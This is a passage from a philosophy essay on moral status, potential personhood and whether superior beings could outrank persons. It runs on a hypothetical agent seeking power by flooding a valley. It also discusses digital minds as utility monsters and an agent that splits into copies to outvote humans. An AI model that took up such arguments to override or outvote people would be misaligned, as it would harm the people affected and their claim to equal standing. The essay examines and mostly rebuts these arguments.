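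Manninen replies that these examples all involve rights that require holding a position, as only a king can have a king's rights. The examples can't settle whether only an actual person can have a right to life, because that is the question in dispute. This reply is correct on that point. Feinberg shows that potential rights do not automatically become present ones, but the reason for giving persons a right may also apply to beings that are not yet persons.

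Manninen uses the example of health insurance. Healthy people are only potentially ill, yet they have as good a claim to insurance as sick people, because both groups benefit from having it. The analogy is not very close, since healthy people already have plans that an illness could ruin. A newborn has no plans, so someone who thinks it has a right to life must say what in its own situation supports that right.

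*The Supposed Rights of the Fetus* (Blackford, 2002) examines Jim Stone's argument that infants have an interest in growing up. Stone thinks we have a duty not to deprive creatures of the conscious goods that it is their nature to attain, and that the duty is stronger when the goods are greater. He considers self-awareness a greater good than mere sentience, so he thinks the duty to infants is powerful. He limits this argument to strong potentiality, in which a being follows the path of development set by its own nature and is still the same being at the end.

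Feinberg held that something without awareness, beliefs or desires has no interests at all. This is a serious objection to Stone's view of early embryos, but a weaker one to his view of infants, who can at least feel. Blackford objects instead that the rule against killing babies may come from the bond between parents and children and from a community's hopes for its future, rather than from rights that babies hold. That may be how the rule arose among humans, but the agent has no bond with the valley's children and no stake in the community's future. If Blackford's explanation were complete, the agent would have to consider the parents' grief and any pain the children might feel, but it would owe the children nothing on account of the lives they stood to lose.

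### Losing a future

Marquis (1989), in *Why Abortion is Immoral*, starts from what makes it wrong to kill an adult:

1. It is wrong to kill people like us.
2. What mainly makes it wrong is that the victim loses the experiences, activities, projects and enjoyments that would have made up the rest of their life.
3. An infant has a future of this kind, and so does a normal fetus.
4. Therefore killing an infant or a normal fetus is also seriously wrong, unless there is some extremely strong reason for it.

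Marquis says that this argument relies on the value of a being's future, not on the idea of a potential person. The infant has a valuable future now, in the same sense that an adult does. The argument also explains why it is wrong to kill someone who is asleep, or who will be unconscious for a month and then recover, although neither has any conscious wish to live at the time. Because the argument does not depend on species, it would also be wrong to kill beings on another planet if they have futures like ours. Marquis leaves open whether some animals have such futures.

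A common objection is that contraception would be just as wrong, because it too prevents a valuable future. Marquis answers that nobody loses that future. Picking out either the sperm or the egg as the victim would be arbitrary, and counting both as victims would mean two lost futures instead of one. The combination of sperm and egg cannot be the victim either, because at the time of contraception there are hundreds of millions of possible combinations and no actual one. McMahan reaches a similar result by arguing that the sperm and egg stop existing when they fuse, so neither could ever enjoy the person's life. These replies seem to answer the objection, but they do not help with a kitten that someone could turn into a person, since the kitten is a definite individual and might survive the change.

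Marquis's claim is about killing, and equality is harder to derive from it. If killing is wrong because of what the victim loses, it should be worse when the victim loses more. An agent with a million rich years ahead of it would lose more than a child with eighty, and a child would lose more than its grandmother. This conflicts with the equal wrongness thesis, on which a victim's age and intelligence make no difference to how wrong the killing is. Marquis could say that any valuable future creates the same strong presumption against killing, but then having a valuable future becomes another range property, and the variations objection applies again.

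McMahan agrees that death deprives an infant of a great deal, but doubts that the size of the loss is what matters. He thinks we should consider a being's time-relative interests, meaning what it now has reason to care about for its own sake. The strength of such an interest depends on how much good the future holds and on how closely the being is connected to its later self, through both the continuity of its brain and its psychology. McMahan gives no formula, but a simple version would be t = v × k, where t is the strength of the interest, v is the value of the future and k, between 0 and 1, measures the connection. If an infant's future is worth 80 and k is 0.05, because the infant will remember nothing of its present life and has no plans to carry forward, its interest in living is 4. If an adult's future is worth 40 and k is 0.9, the adult's interest is 36, although the infant loses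 twice as much.

In McMahan's theory, adults have a further protection because they are persons. Killing a person fails to show respect, however strong or weak that person's interest in continuing to live. The fetus lacks this protection, and McMahan argues that its potential to become a person does not provide it. That potential matters only as part of what makes the fetus's future good, so v already includes it.

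This view has trouble explaining why it would be wrong for the agent to put something in the valley's water that permanently stops the infants' minds from developing. The infants' present interest in becoming persons is weak, and it would stay weak because their minds would never develop the connections with their own futures that would strengthen it. McMahan gives a similar example, in which a pregnant woman takes a drug that spares her a moderate disability but leaves her fetus with a severe cognitive one. He agrees that this seems clearly wrong and that time-relative interests do not explain why.

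One explanation he considers is that a being is unfortunate when it falls far below what it once had the inborn potential to achieve. On this view, potential helps to identify what would damage a being, even if it confers no status. The poisoned water would damage the infants in the valley in a way that it would not damage mice with the same abilities.

### Genes, lost possibilities and future consciousness

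The philosopher S. Matthew Liao tries to explain the moral status of infants without relying on their future. In his view, a being has a person's rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning the physical code from which the ability to act on moral reasons develops. Infants already have this code. Most people with severe cognitive disabilities have it too, because usually something has interfered with the code's effects but left the code itself intact.

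However, it is unclear why the code should matter apart from what it leads to. A skin cell contains a copy of it, and nobody thinks skin cells have rights. Liao can limit the view to whole organisms, but the natural reason for this limit again appeals to potential, since an organism can grow into a moral agent and a skin cell normally can't.

Shelly Kagan's view, modal personism, considers past potential as well as future potential. A modal person is someone who is not a person but could have been one. If a car accident destroys an infant's capacity to reason, the infant will never be a person but would have become one without the accident. Kagan proposes that such a human being counts for more than an animal with the same abilities. Rawls comes close to this idea when he says that people who could take part in the original agreement if not for chance circumstances are assured equal justice.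 He admits that those who permanently lack moral personality may present a difficulty, but he does not pursue it.

Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, explains the fuller theory that Kagan developed in a later book. On this theory, a being's status depends on the capacities it has, those it stands to have, and those it could have had. The last two come in degrees. Someone with a genetic disability is a strong modal person, meaning one who could easily have been a person, if a slightly different genome would have made them one. Fido, a dog in Lloyd's example, is a very weak modal person because he would be a person only in a world very different from ours, such as one where gene therapy for dogs was already widespread. Kagan uses potential to explain the high status of infants, and the capacities people could have had to explain the high status of those with severe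 cognitive disabilities.

There are several objections to Kagan's view:

- DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, compares a modal person to a kicker who misses a field goal he could easily have made. His fans may regret a near miss more than a wild one, but his team still gets no points.
- DeGrazia also imagines two infants born without cerebral hemispheres, one because something went wrong in the womb and the other because of its genes. If the second could not have existed with different genes, only the first could have been a person. It is hard to believe that the first therefore has a higher status.
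- Kagan's original definition covers only those who can no longer become persons. McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, says it is impossible to believe that an infant without the parts of the brain needed for consciousness has a higher status than a normal infant, so Kagan should include potential persons too. If he does, dogs that gene therapy could transform may also qualify.

Kagan's use of degrees answers part of the last objection, since an infant is much closer to being a person than a dog is. He also rejects the assumption about genes that the case of the two infants relies on. The comparison with the kicker is harder to answer. What might have been gives us a reason to feel sorry for someone, but Kagan still has to explain why it gives that person a stronger claim. Lloyd sees a general dilemma. Theories based on actual capacities give some disabled people too low a status, while theories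 that avoid this rely on properties so remote from the individual that it is hard to see why they matter. He prefers to give all or almost all animals, including humans, the same status.

Elizabeth Harman instead holds that a being has moral status if it is conscious at any time in its existence. An embryo that will become conscious therefore already has status, but one that dies first never does. One odd result is that someone who destroys an early embryo ensures that it never had status. The agent could not remove the status of anyone in the valley who is already conscious, because nothing it does now can change the fact that they have been conscious. But the mouse's status is as secure as the child's, so a separate principle is needed to explain how much each counts. A supporter could say that a child's death is worse than a mouse's because the child loses more, which is close to Marquis's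 explanation.

### The kitten and the superchimp

The best-known test of potential comes from Tooley, in *Abortion and Infanticide*, who imagines a chemical that makes a kitten grow up with the mental abilities of an adult human. The argument runs as follows:

1. A cat that had developed these abilities would have the same right to life as a human adult.
2. It would not be seriously wrong to refrain from injecting an ordinary newborn kitten, and to kill it instead.
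3. If starting a process and stopping it both take very little effort, and the motives and other effects are the same, refraining from starting it is morally no different from stopping it before it produces its result.
4. Therefore, if someone injects a kitten by accident, it is not seriously wrong to stop the process, even by killing the kitten, before it has developed the new abilities.
5. The injected kitten has the same potential as a human infant. It only acquired that potential later.
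6. Therefore, if killing an infant is seriously wrong, the reason can't be its potential.

Tooley thinks that a right to life requires a concept of oneself as a continuing subject of experiences. He accepts that newborns lack this concept, and that killing them shortly after birth can be permissible.

Much of the argument depends on the third step, which Tooley calls the moral symmetry principle. He supports it with an example in which Jones wants Smith dead. In one version, Jones shoots him. In the other, Jones sees that a bomb is about to kill Smith and gladly says nothing. The two acts seem about equally bad, but Smith has a right to life in both versions, so the example doesn't show that failing to give a being the potential to become a person is like taking that potential away. Blackford notes that, for Stone, letting a potential person die is the equivalent of killing one. On that view,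 the kitten acquires its interest in growing up when the chemical enters its brain, and stopping the process frustrates an interest that the untreated kitten never had.

Anyone who gives this reply must protect the injected kitten as well as the infant. That may be less absurd than Tooley supposes, since many people would hesitate to kill a kitten that was a week away from speaking its first sentence. On this view, the fifth step is correct, and what matters is the potential a being has now, however it got it. The stronger agent could not dismiss a creature's claims on the ground that its potential came from an injection.

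The same is true of abilities a creature already has, as McMahan's superchimp example illustrates. A newborn chimpanzee receives gene therapy, grows up with the mind of a ten-year-old child, and lives that way for some years. Brain damage then reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among the others. McMahan uses the case against the view that a being is unfortunate only if it does badly for a member of its species. By that standard, the superchimp is doing well. But people regard the same decline in a ten-year-old child as tragic, and it seems arbitrary to deny that the superchimp is unfortunate too.

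The superchimp suffered a real loss, even though the abilities it lost were never part of its inborn nature. It does not follow that ordinary chimpanzees, which never had such abilities, are deprived. McMahan then supposes that the changes are heritable and that the clever chimpanzees come to outnumber the rest. The ordinary ones would now be below average, but their lives would be no worse than before. Similarly, the adults in the valley do not become unfortunate just because a stronger agent has arrived.

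Another of McMahan's cases is more damaging to the idea that equality rests on inborn potential. Suppose scientists discover that all dogs have always had a latent ability to reach the mental level of a four-year-old child, if trained intensively from puppyhood for five or six years. McMahan doubts that anyone would conclude that untrained dogs had always had the status of persons. One could reply that inborn potential counts only if it would emerge in ordinary surroundings. But human children also need years of attention, and they learn no language unless other people speak to them. The infant and the dog differ mainly in how much help they need, and it is hard to see why that difference should determine who counts as a moral equal.

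### When an agent can raise any creature

Suppose the stronger agent can raise any creature to its own level. It might insert genes that make an animal's brain grow a little each month, as in a case McMahan describes. The mice, the children and the adults would all be potential equals of the agent. If potential is enough for equal status, the agent may not drown a mouse, just as it may not kill another agent like itself. The mice would also have gained this status on the day the agent perfected its technique, although nothing in them had changed.

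The requirement of identity rules out some cases. Blackford discusses a story in which aliens capture a space explorer and plan to turn his cells into hundreds of thousands of people, which would destroy him. He is surely allowed to escape, and a defender of potential can agree, because none of his cells would itself become a person. However, the requirement does not rule out the mice if they change gradually. DeGrazia argues that a dog could survive becoming a person, because its biological life and its conscious life would both continue. Every human adult has gone through a comparable change since birth.

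One response is to count only inborn potential. This protects the children, excludes the mice, and stops the agent's technology from changing anyone's status. But it also excludes people born with severe cognitive disabilities, unless another principle includes them, and it does not deal well with the case of the trainable dogs. It also does not make the adults equal to the agent, because their equality would still depend on the minimum they already meet.

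Another response is to weight potential by how likely a being is to realise it. An infant with a 95 per cent chance of becoming a person would have nearly a person's status, and a mouse with one chance in a million would have almost none of the extra status that potential confers. But the agent controls these chances. It could lower the mice's status by resolving never to enhance them, and the children's by deciding on the flood. McMahan notices a similar problem in the case of a woman who defends an abortion by saying that her child would have a poor life. The life would be poor only because she would refuse the child a treatment.

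To avoid this, one could calculate the chances as if the agent left everyone alone. The children would then have a high chance and the mice none, roughly the same result as counting only inborn potential. One could instead assume that the agent does what it ought to do, but that requires already knowing whether it ought to enhance the mice.

The third response accepts that conferred potential matters and concludes that the agent may have a duty to realise it. Writers on animals call this uplift, a word from David Brin's science fiction. The futurist George Dvorsky argued in 2008 that humans would be obliged to uplift animals when they could, partly by extending Rawls's original position to other species. The bioethicist Sarah Chan argued in 2009 that if enhancing humans can be a duty, enhancing animals can be one too.

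McMahan explains why this is hard to dismiss. Imagine a human fetus that, without treatment, will never think better than a dog, and a gene therapy that would enable either the fetus or a dog to become a person. Most people think there is a strong reason to treat the fetus for its own sake and no such reason to treat the dog. There are three options:

- There is little reason, for the sake of either, to provide the treatment.
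- There is a strong reason to treat both.
- There is some morally important difference between them.

Almost everyone would prefer the third option, but McMahan finds no difference that would justify it. The two have the same mental capacities and the same potential, and he does not think species matters in itself. The parents' wishes are a reason to treat the fetus, but not one that concerns the fetus's own good.

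Time-relative interests support the first option. Becoming a person would be a great good for the dog, but the dog is psychologically so distant from that person that it has little reason to care about this good now. McMahan asks his readers to imagine becoming like a god, with a vastly greater intellect and emotions they cannot now conceive of. Even if they survived the change, it would be too much like becoming someone else to be very attractive. The adults in the valley might reasonably turn down the agent's offer to raise them to its level for the same reason. Unlike the mice, they could say so. Whether the agent may improve others without their agreement is a further question about benevolent rule.

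The first option requires McMahan to accept that there is little reason to treat the impaired fetus for its own sake, which he calls highly counterintuitive. Supporters of uplift can therefore say that their view is no stranger than the alternative. But a duty to uplift would depend on how much the mice stood to gain, and it would not show that they were already the agent's equals, just as a duty to teach children to read does not show that they can already read. So the third response gives the agent a new reason not to drown the mice, but it does not establish equality.

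Potential seems to explain what beings can lose better than it justifies equal status. The table shows whether each view gives a being the same strong protection against killing as an ordinary adult who is awake. The ordinary kitten lives in a world where the chemical exists, but nobody plans to use it on the kitten. The injected kitten has not yet changed, and the person has been disabled since birth.

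| View | Infant | Sleeping adult | Ordinary kitten | Injected kitten | Person with a permanent severe cognitive disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present capacities only | No | Yes, the capacities remain during sleep | No | Not yet | No |
| Any identity-preserving potential | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if treatment is possible in principle |
| Inborn potential only | Yes | Yes | No | No, if the potential must date from birth | No |
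| Marquis on a future like ours | Yes | Yes | Left open | Yes | Left open |
| McMahan on time-relative interests and respect | Weaker protection | Yes | Weaker protection | Weaker protection until it becomes a person | Weaker protection |
| Liao on the genetic basis for moral agency | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the chemical supplies that basis | Usually yes |
| Kagan on actual, potential and modal capacities | Nearly | Yes | No | Probably more than an ordinary kitten | Nearly |
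| Harman on consciousness at any time | Counts, degree left open | Counts, degree left open | Counts, degree left open | Counts, degree left open | Counts, degree left open |

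## Whether a superior being could count for more than a person

Most people think that humans may sacrifice animals for purposes that would never justify sacrificing a human, such as testing a drug. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks whether beings from another galaxy might be as far above us as we usually think we are above animals, and whether they could then use us in the same way. If people may dam a river and drown the voles on its banks, it is not obvious why the stronger agent in the valley may not flood it and drown the people who live there.

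Nozick describes a hierarchy with three statuses:

- Nobody may sacrifice a being of the first status for anyone else's sake.
- Others may sacrifice a being of the second status, but only for the sake of beings higher on the scale.
- Others may sacrifice a being of the third status for the sake of beings at the same level or higher.

Humans have never had to deal with a superior being, and until they do, the first two statuses require exactly the same conduct. The strong protections that people grant one another therefore cannot show whether humans have the first status or the second, although it is natural to give humans the first and animals the third.

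Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from the same book, describes a position he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Under this position, people may sacrifice an animal whenever the total benefit exceeds the animal's loss, but they may not sacrifice a person for the benefit of others. Nozick thinks this protects animals too little. The agent could adopt a similar position, with utilitarianism for persons and Kantianism for itself and its equals. It would then count the inhabitants' losses in full but still flood the valley whenever its own gain was larger.

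### Whether there is a threshold above personhood

The philosopher Allen Buchanan defends the usual view in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He assumes that everyone with the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status. The important characteristic is a capacity for practical reasoning, or for holding others accountable and being accountable to them. In his view, someone who reasons far better than the rest of us would be an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher status. Like Rawls, he bases equal status on a range property, but he cautiously adds that there is no second range with a higher threshold. He warns that being unable to imagine a higher status doesn't make the idea incoherent, but he finds it unconvincing until someone describes the threshold for it.

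Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that a threshold need not be the last one. He uses the philosopher Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in a capacity changes status. Above a weak one, moderate improvements don't change it, but larger ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to a Spanish school that sorts its students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal, but only a large enough improvement moves a student up. If "moderate" covers the whole range of ability among human persons, they are all equals whether the threshold is strong or weak, so their equality is no evidence that it is strong.

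Shelly Kagan reaches a similar structure by accepting the reasoning behind the variations objection. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, people count for more than animals, and "superior beings" might count for more than people. Kagan finds this possibility humbling but acceptable. He is more concerned that ordinary adults would differ slightly in status. One remedy he considers is that status rises in steps, staying constant across each range of capacity. He thinks many such ranges are more plausible than one, because it would be suspicious if the only one happened to match the normal human range.

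On the scale used earlier, where the adults scored 40 and 90 and the agent 10,000, one step might run from 20 to 1,000 and the next might start at 1,000. But someone could then ask why 999 and 1,000 differ in status when 40 and 90 do not. Gray's *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (2020) supports weak thresholds with Stan Husi's version of the complaint that a minimum makes all further ability redundant. This is a fair complaint about a single strong threshold, but many differences in ability don't affect status under weak thresholds either. Weak thresholds make a higher status possible, but they give no reason to put a step in any particular place.

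### What a higher status could consist of

David DeGrazia tries to give the description Buchanan asked for. He imagines that by 2145 genetic enhancement has produced a population whose members each learn ten to twelve languages and remember their early childhoods clearly. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, and they judge as well under stress as at leisure. They so rarely act against their better judgement that they consider it a sign of a psychological disorder. Some of them conclude that ordinary people have a lower status because they are "haphazard" moral agents.

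One might reply that ordinary people are still accountable for what they do, which is all that Buchanan requires. DeGrazia answers that a well-trained dog is slightly accountable too, since its owner can expect it to come when called and not to bite family friends. People who still rank the dog below themselves are relying on a large difference in degree, and the enhanced population could do the same. DeGrazia concludes that the enhanced would be about as justified in ranking themselves above persons as persons are in ranking themselves above animals. He thinks anyone who accepts the first threshold should accept a second one, though he tentatively prefers to give up levels of status altogether.

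Buchanan replies that crossing the first threshold changes how others must treat a being. If it can respond to reasons, others must reason with it instead of manipulating it, need a special justification for coercing it, and may hold it responsible. He can't see how having more of the capacity could make a comparable difference. Requiring such a difference seems the right test for a higher status. DeGrazia's enhanced people might deserve more trust or be better suited to serve as judges, but Rawls already allowed for that without giving anyone greater basic rights. To pass Buchanan's test, someone would have to name a way of treating them that would wrong them but not an ordinary person.

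Agar thinks it unreasonable to expect persons to name a capacity that would give a being a higher moral status than theirs. If that status depends on a form of practical reasoning, anyone who properly understood the reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would already have the status. Agar compares this to understanding Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which involves being able to produce the key steps of the proof, not just report its conclusion. A being just below the threshold might notice that others often make it suffer for their benefit but not grasp why they are entitled to.

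Agar therefore argues for the higher status indirectly:

1. There is no upper limit to how good practical reasoning can become. It is like mathematics in this respect and unlike knowledge of English, which someone could in principle have completely.
2. The range of mental powers that we know about already contains three statuses. Rocks have none, animals that can feel have some, and persons have more.
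3. It is unlikely that the vast range above human powers contains no further status.
4. Beings with much greater understanding would therefore probably recognise a status above that of persons.
5. If those beings are sincere, persons should defer to them, as a moderately talented student of mathematics defers to someone far better.

Agar calls this a moderately strong argument. He compares it with the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which has to generalise from one known case, while the argument about status starts from three. But these three cases are moral judgements, not observations, and Singer would reject the judgement that a person's interests have more weight than similar interests of an animal. There is also a gap between the second and third steps. Something new appears at each of the known boundaries, first feeling and then accountability, but the length of the range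 above them does not show that anything else will appear there. For example, the number line has no end either, but it changes from negative to positive only once.

Deference is also riskier here than in mathematics, because the agent gains a valley if the inhabitants accept that they count for less, while a better mathematician usually gains nothing if a student accepts a proof. Agar limits deference to sincere beings, but the inhabitants could not easily check the agent's sincerity or check its reasoning at all.

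Michael Hauskeller doubts there are good grounds for expecting enhanced humans to have a higher moral status. He thinks talk of moral status is mostly a convenient shorthand for differences in capacity that strike us as morally relevant. Rocks, for example, have no moral status because they can't feel or think, so nothing we do can hurt them. If he is right, calling the agent a higher-status being adds nothing to a list of its abilities, and we would still have to ask which ability makes which treatment wrong.

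In *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, Rakić (2015) thinks the relevant ability is easy to describe. It is the ability to always act on one's moral judgement. Ordinary people often know what is right and fail to do it, like a tired man who takes the last seat on a bus in front of a heavily pregnant woman. Rakić argues that a being that never failed in this way would differ from us in kind and would therefore have a higher status. This criterion is definite, but it measures how good an agent is, which does not usually affect how much someone counts. Nobody thinks it is less wrong to kill a person who often breaks promises than one who reliably keeps them.

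### Whether persons would lose their protection

If persons are inviolable, meaning that others may not sacrifice them for a greater good, it is unclear what more a higher-status being could have. According to Agar, Jeff McMahan answers that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people would accept sacrificing a few workers at a nuclear power plant if nothing else could stop the reactor from destroying a town. So saving enough lives would justify sacrificing an innocent person, and the number needed might be greater for a higher-status being. If it took saving 1,000 lives to justify sacrificing one of the adults in the valley, for example, it might take saving 10,000 to justify sacrificing the agent.

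This explains what a higher status could mean, but it doesn't show that any being would have it. It also takes little away from persons. In an emergency where either an adult or the agent had to die, the adult would be worse placed, but the adults' own number could stay at 1,000.

Agar expects persons to lose much more, because higher-status beings could also sacrifice them in what he calls supreme opportunities, where the aim is to gain a large benefit rather than prevent a disaster. At present, doctors may not kill one person in an experiment to develop a treatment for others, however valuable the treatment. Agar considers two explanations for this, that persons are capable of practical reasoning and that they have the highest status of anyone involved. Only the first would still be true after higher-status beings arrived. He favours the second because of how people treat beings of lower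 status, feeding carrots to rabbits and experimenting on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. If higher-status beings developed from humans and had diseases of their own, humans might be their ideal experimental subjects, as monkeys are ours.

The flood in the valley is an opportunity of this kind, since the agent wants power and faces no disaster. But Agar's examples fit the first explanation equally well. It is permissible to feed the carrot to the rabbit because the carrot cannot feel, and this reason doesn't require ranking the two. People who defend the experiments on monkeys usually point to something that monkeys lack, such as the ability to reason about their lives, but the adults in the valley have it. Agar's explanation also makes a person's rights depend on who else exists. The adults would lose their protection against the flood because something better had appeared,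 even though they had not changed.

Common beliefs about humans with severe cognitive disabilities don't fit a ranking by capacity either. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, observes that most people would allow someone to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult. Yet nobody in our society suggests killing a human whose psychological capacities are similar to or lower than the chimpanzee's, even to save several other people. McMahan thinks no one has yet shown how these beliefs can be consistent. People could resolve the conflict by protecting the chimpanzee, but that would remove part of the pattern on which Agar relies. They could instead lower the status of the disabled human, but they would then have a weaker objection to an agent that proposed to lower theirs.

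Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, goes further than Agar or DeGrazia. Terrill claims that respect-based views of moral status, which hold that persons have dignity because of their rational capacities, are committed to giving radically enhanced beings a higher status, and not only to admitting that they might have one. The argument uses three levels:

1. A being with sophisticated cognitive capacities has full moral status.
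2. A being with only rudimentary capacities has partial status.
3. A being with neither has no status.
4. Post-persons, as much of the literature calls higher-status beings, would have sophisticated capacities.
5. If they existed, the capacities of ordinary persons would be rudimentary.
6. Therefore post-persons would have full status and ordinary persons only partial status.

Terrill accepts Buchanan's claim that no status is higher than full moral status, and concludes that persons would turn out never to have had it. On this account, the belief that they have it is a convenient fiction.

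The fifth step is the weak one. The adults' reasoning is rudimentary compared with the agent's, but respect-based views do not usually make dignity depend on a comparison. A person who can weigh reasons and make long-term plans can still do so when someone else is better at it. Terrill also defines post-persons as beings with a higher status than persons, so their existence already implies that persons do not have the highest status. Terrill acknowledges this objection and replies that the commitment comes from the respect that such capacities deserve. However, Buchanan can agree that these capacities deserve respect but deny that they deserve more than ours.

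Gray proposes that moral status depends on vulnerability, so that the more easily a being can be harmed, the higher its status. Gray expects radically enhanced people to control their own mental states, perhaps with implants that use light to stimulate or quieten particular brain cells. They could switch off pain, fear and boredom, which would make them harder to harm and so give them a lower moral status than ours.

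Gray supports this with two cases. In the first, a patient needs an organ, and volunteers are available at two hospitals, only one of which uses anaesthetics. Gray argues that it would be better to take the organ from the donor who will feel no pain, and that an enhanced donor is like one who always has anaesthetic. In the second, a ship is sinking. Gray argues that the enhanced passengers should board the lifeboats last, because they can drown without terror and their greater abilities have already let them experience more of life than others of the same age.

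These cases give good reasons to spare the more vulnerable being, but those reasons depend on how much each would suffer or lose. A woman born unable to feel pain might also be the best donor, and nobody would infer that she has a lower status than the other volunteers. An enhanced passenger might also lose far more by dying, even if they felt no fear. Gray's argument is more useful as a warning about the agent's interests. If the agent can end its own disappointment at will, going without the extra power may be a smaller loss for it than for someone who had to live with the disappointment.

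### Whether it would be wrong to create such beings

Agar thinks higher-status beings are possible but that people should not create them. He assumes that they would never mistreat anyone and would impose on persons only the sacrifices that their higher status made legitimate. Persons could not complain about those sacrifices, but they could complain about the earlier decision to create beings with such strong claims. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* calls this kind of harm a metaharm, because it makes harming someone permissible in more circumstances. Agar doubts that persons would receive enough in return. Monkeys contribute to research on Parkinson's disease, yet doctors would offer the resulting treatments to a monkey only after treating every human patient. Agar thinks the risk is a sufficient reason not to create higher-status beings, since nobody has a duty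 to create them.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, finds two problems with this. First, monkeys may well be worse off because humans exist, but humans often mistreat them, whereas Agar assumes that higher-status beings would not mistreat us. The right comparison is with a world in which humans treated animals only in justified ways. If morality requires people to compensate the animals they harm, animals might be no worse off in that world than in one without humans.

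The second problem is that other goods might outweigh the harm to persons. Douglas imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add persons to a world of animals. The animals would be worse off, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it isn't clear that adding them would be wrong. People deciding whether to create higher-status beings are in a similar position. The case for creating such beings might be stronger if existing people became them, since those people would themselves benefit.

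Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, rejects Buchanan's answer to the worry about enhancement. He argues instead that even if enhancement made ordinary humans less immune to permissible harm, it need not worsen the overall distribution of immunity, because the enhanced would have more. That may answer someone judging the distribution from outside, but it offers little to the ordinary humans whose own immunity would shrink.

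Rakić argues that we have a duty to create such beings, provided that they are morally enhanced. Humans already hesitate to wipe out some species they rank below themselves, so morally better beings would probably hesitate even more, especially since they would owe their existence to us. Rakić admits that they might still sacrifice us in some cases, and tries to prove that their decision to annihilate us would be morally superior to our wish to survive, because morally enhanced beings make better moral judgements than we do.

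This does not follow from Rakić's own definition, on which moral enhancement makes a being more inclined to do what it *believes* is right. An unwavering fanatic fits that definition. Even if the beings also had better judgment overall, they could be wrong in a particular case, as an excellent doctor can be wrong about a patient. If they decided to exterminate everyone, that would be some evidence that they had judged wrongly.

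### Higher status and stronger interests

Douglas criticises DeGrazia's hope that giving up the idea of levels of moral status would protect ordinary people from enhanced ones, because a being can have more at stake without having a higher status. Dramatically enhanced beings would probably have more interests than we do, and stronger ones, so morality could require others to give them far more even if everyone had the same status.

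Nozick's utility monster is the extreme case, an imaginary creature that gains enormously more well-being from any sacrifice than its victims lose. Utilitarianism therefore seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Nozick finds this unacceptable and treats it as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds could come close to being such creatures, partly because they might run much faster than a human brain and so have more experience in the same amount of time.

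Suppose the flood would take 50 units of well-being from each of 1,000 inhabitants, or 50,000 in all. A mind running at human speed would gain 60 units from a year of extra power, so a digital agent running 1,000 times as fast might gain 60,000. Giving every unit equal weight would then favour the flood by 10,000 units. If the agent ran only 200 times as fast, it would gain 12,000 units, and equal weight would rule out the flood. However, an agent with a higher status might count each of its own units five times, which would bring its total back to 60,000.

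The table shows whether the agent may flood the valley under four different rules.

| Rule | The agent gains 12,000 | The agent gains 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for all interests, with no other limit | No | Yes |
| Five times the weight for the agent's interests | Yes | Yes |
| Equal weight, but nobody may sacrifice a person for gain | No | No |
| Equal weight, but only higher-status beings have this protection | No | Yes |

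The first and last rules give the same answers here, but they would differ if the roles were reversed. If the inhabitants could gain 70,000 by flooding the agent's home at a cost to it of 60,000, the first rule would let them do it and the last would not. An agent that defended flooding theirs by appealing to equal consideration would have to accept being flooded in this case, because refusing would mean claiming a higher status.

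Weaker beings may also be at a disadvantage in shared institutions even if they have equal status. Gray describes Buchanan's comparison between people who can play bridge and people who can play only Go Fish, a simple children's game. The bridge players may reasonably play without the others, who can contribute nothing to their game. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* makes a similar comparison with politics. Adults may run a democracy too complex for children to take part in, so beings far more capable than adults might claim a right to run institutions too complex for any ordinary adult. The adults in the valley could lose their say in its future this way, even if no one denied that they were the agent's moral equals.

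### Three routes to superhuman standing

In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel separates the ways a being might deserve priority over humans. One way is to have much more of something that already matters, such as pleasure, rationality, or a capacity for friendship and creative work. He notes that people don't usually give more moral consideration to someone who feels more joy and suffering in everyday life than to someone with an even temper. If this shows that full standing has a threshold, having more of the same quality may add nothing. The exceptions would be an amount so large that it made a difference in kind, or one that gave the being more weight in practice without a higher formal status, as with the utility monster.

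A being might also have a capacity that humans lack altogether. Sea turtles will never understand cryptocurrency, and there may be things that humans are just as unable to imagine. Perhaps sea turtles deserve some consideration because they feel pleasure and pain, and humans deserve more because they can also follow moral norms. Some third capacity might then raise another being above humans. Schwitzgebel admits that he can describe this only in the abstract. Someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter can dismiss the idea, but someone who accepts several grounds of moral standing has no clear reason to think that humans have all of them. This improves on Agar's argument because it requires a new capacity, not just much more practical reasoning. Such a capacity is still only a possibility, and the agent would have to do more than assert that it had one.

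The last route depends on how many persons a being counts as, rather than on the quality of its mind. "One person, one vote" works because people are easy to count, but Schwitzgebel points out that artificial persons might overlap, merge, divide or make copies of themselves that are only partly independent. He calls a being that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again a "fission-fusion monster". There may be no fact about whether such a being deserves the consideration of one person, a hundred, or some number in between.

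This could be a problem in the valley even if the agent fully accepted equality. If it agreed to let everyone vote on the flood, it could split into 2,000 copies the night before, outvote the 1,000 inhabitants, and merge again afterwards. Counting the agent as one voter would prevent this, but that seems unfair if the copies have lived apart for years and become different people. If every copy counts, the agent can have as many votes as it can run copies. Schwitzgebel suggests that different purposes might need different answers, so the agent could count as one being when voting and as many when someone threatened to destroy its copies. It would then sometimes count for more than a person, even though none of its copies would be superior to one.

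### Whether humans might already have the higher status

Most of this debate ignores potential. But if potential can confer status, and technology could turn ordinary adults into higher-status beings, perhaps the adults have the higher status already:

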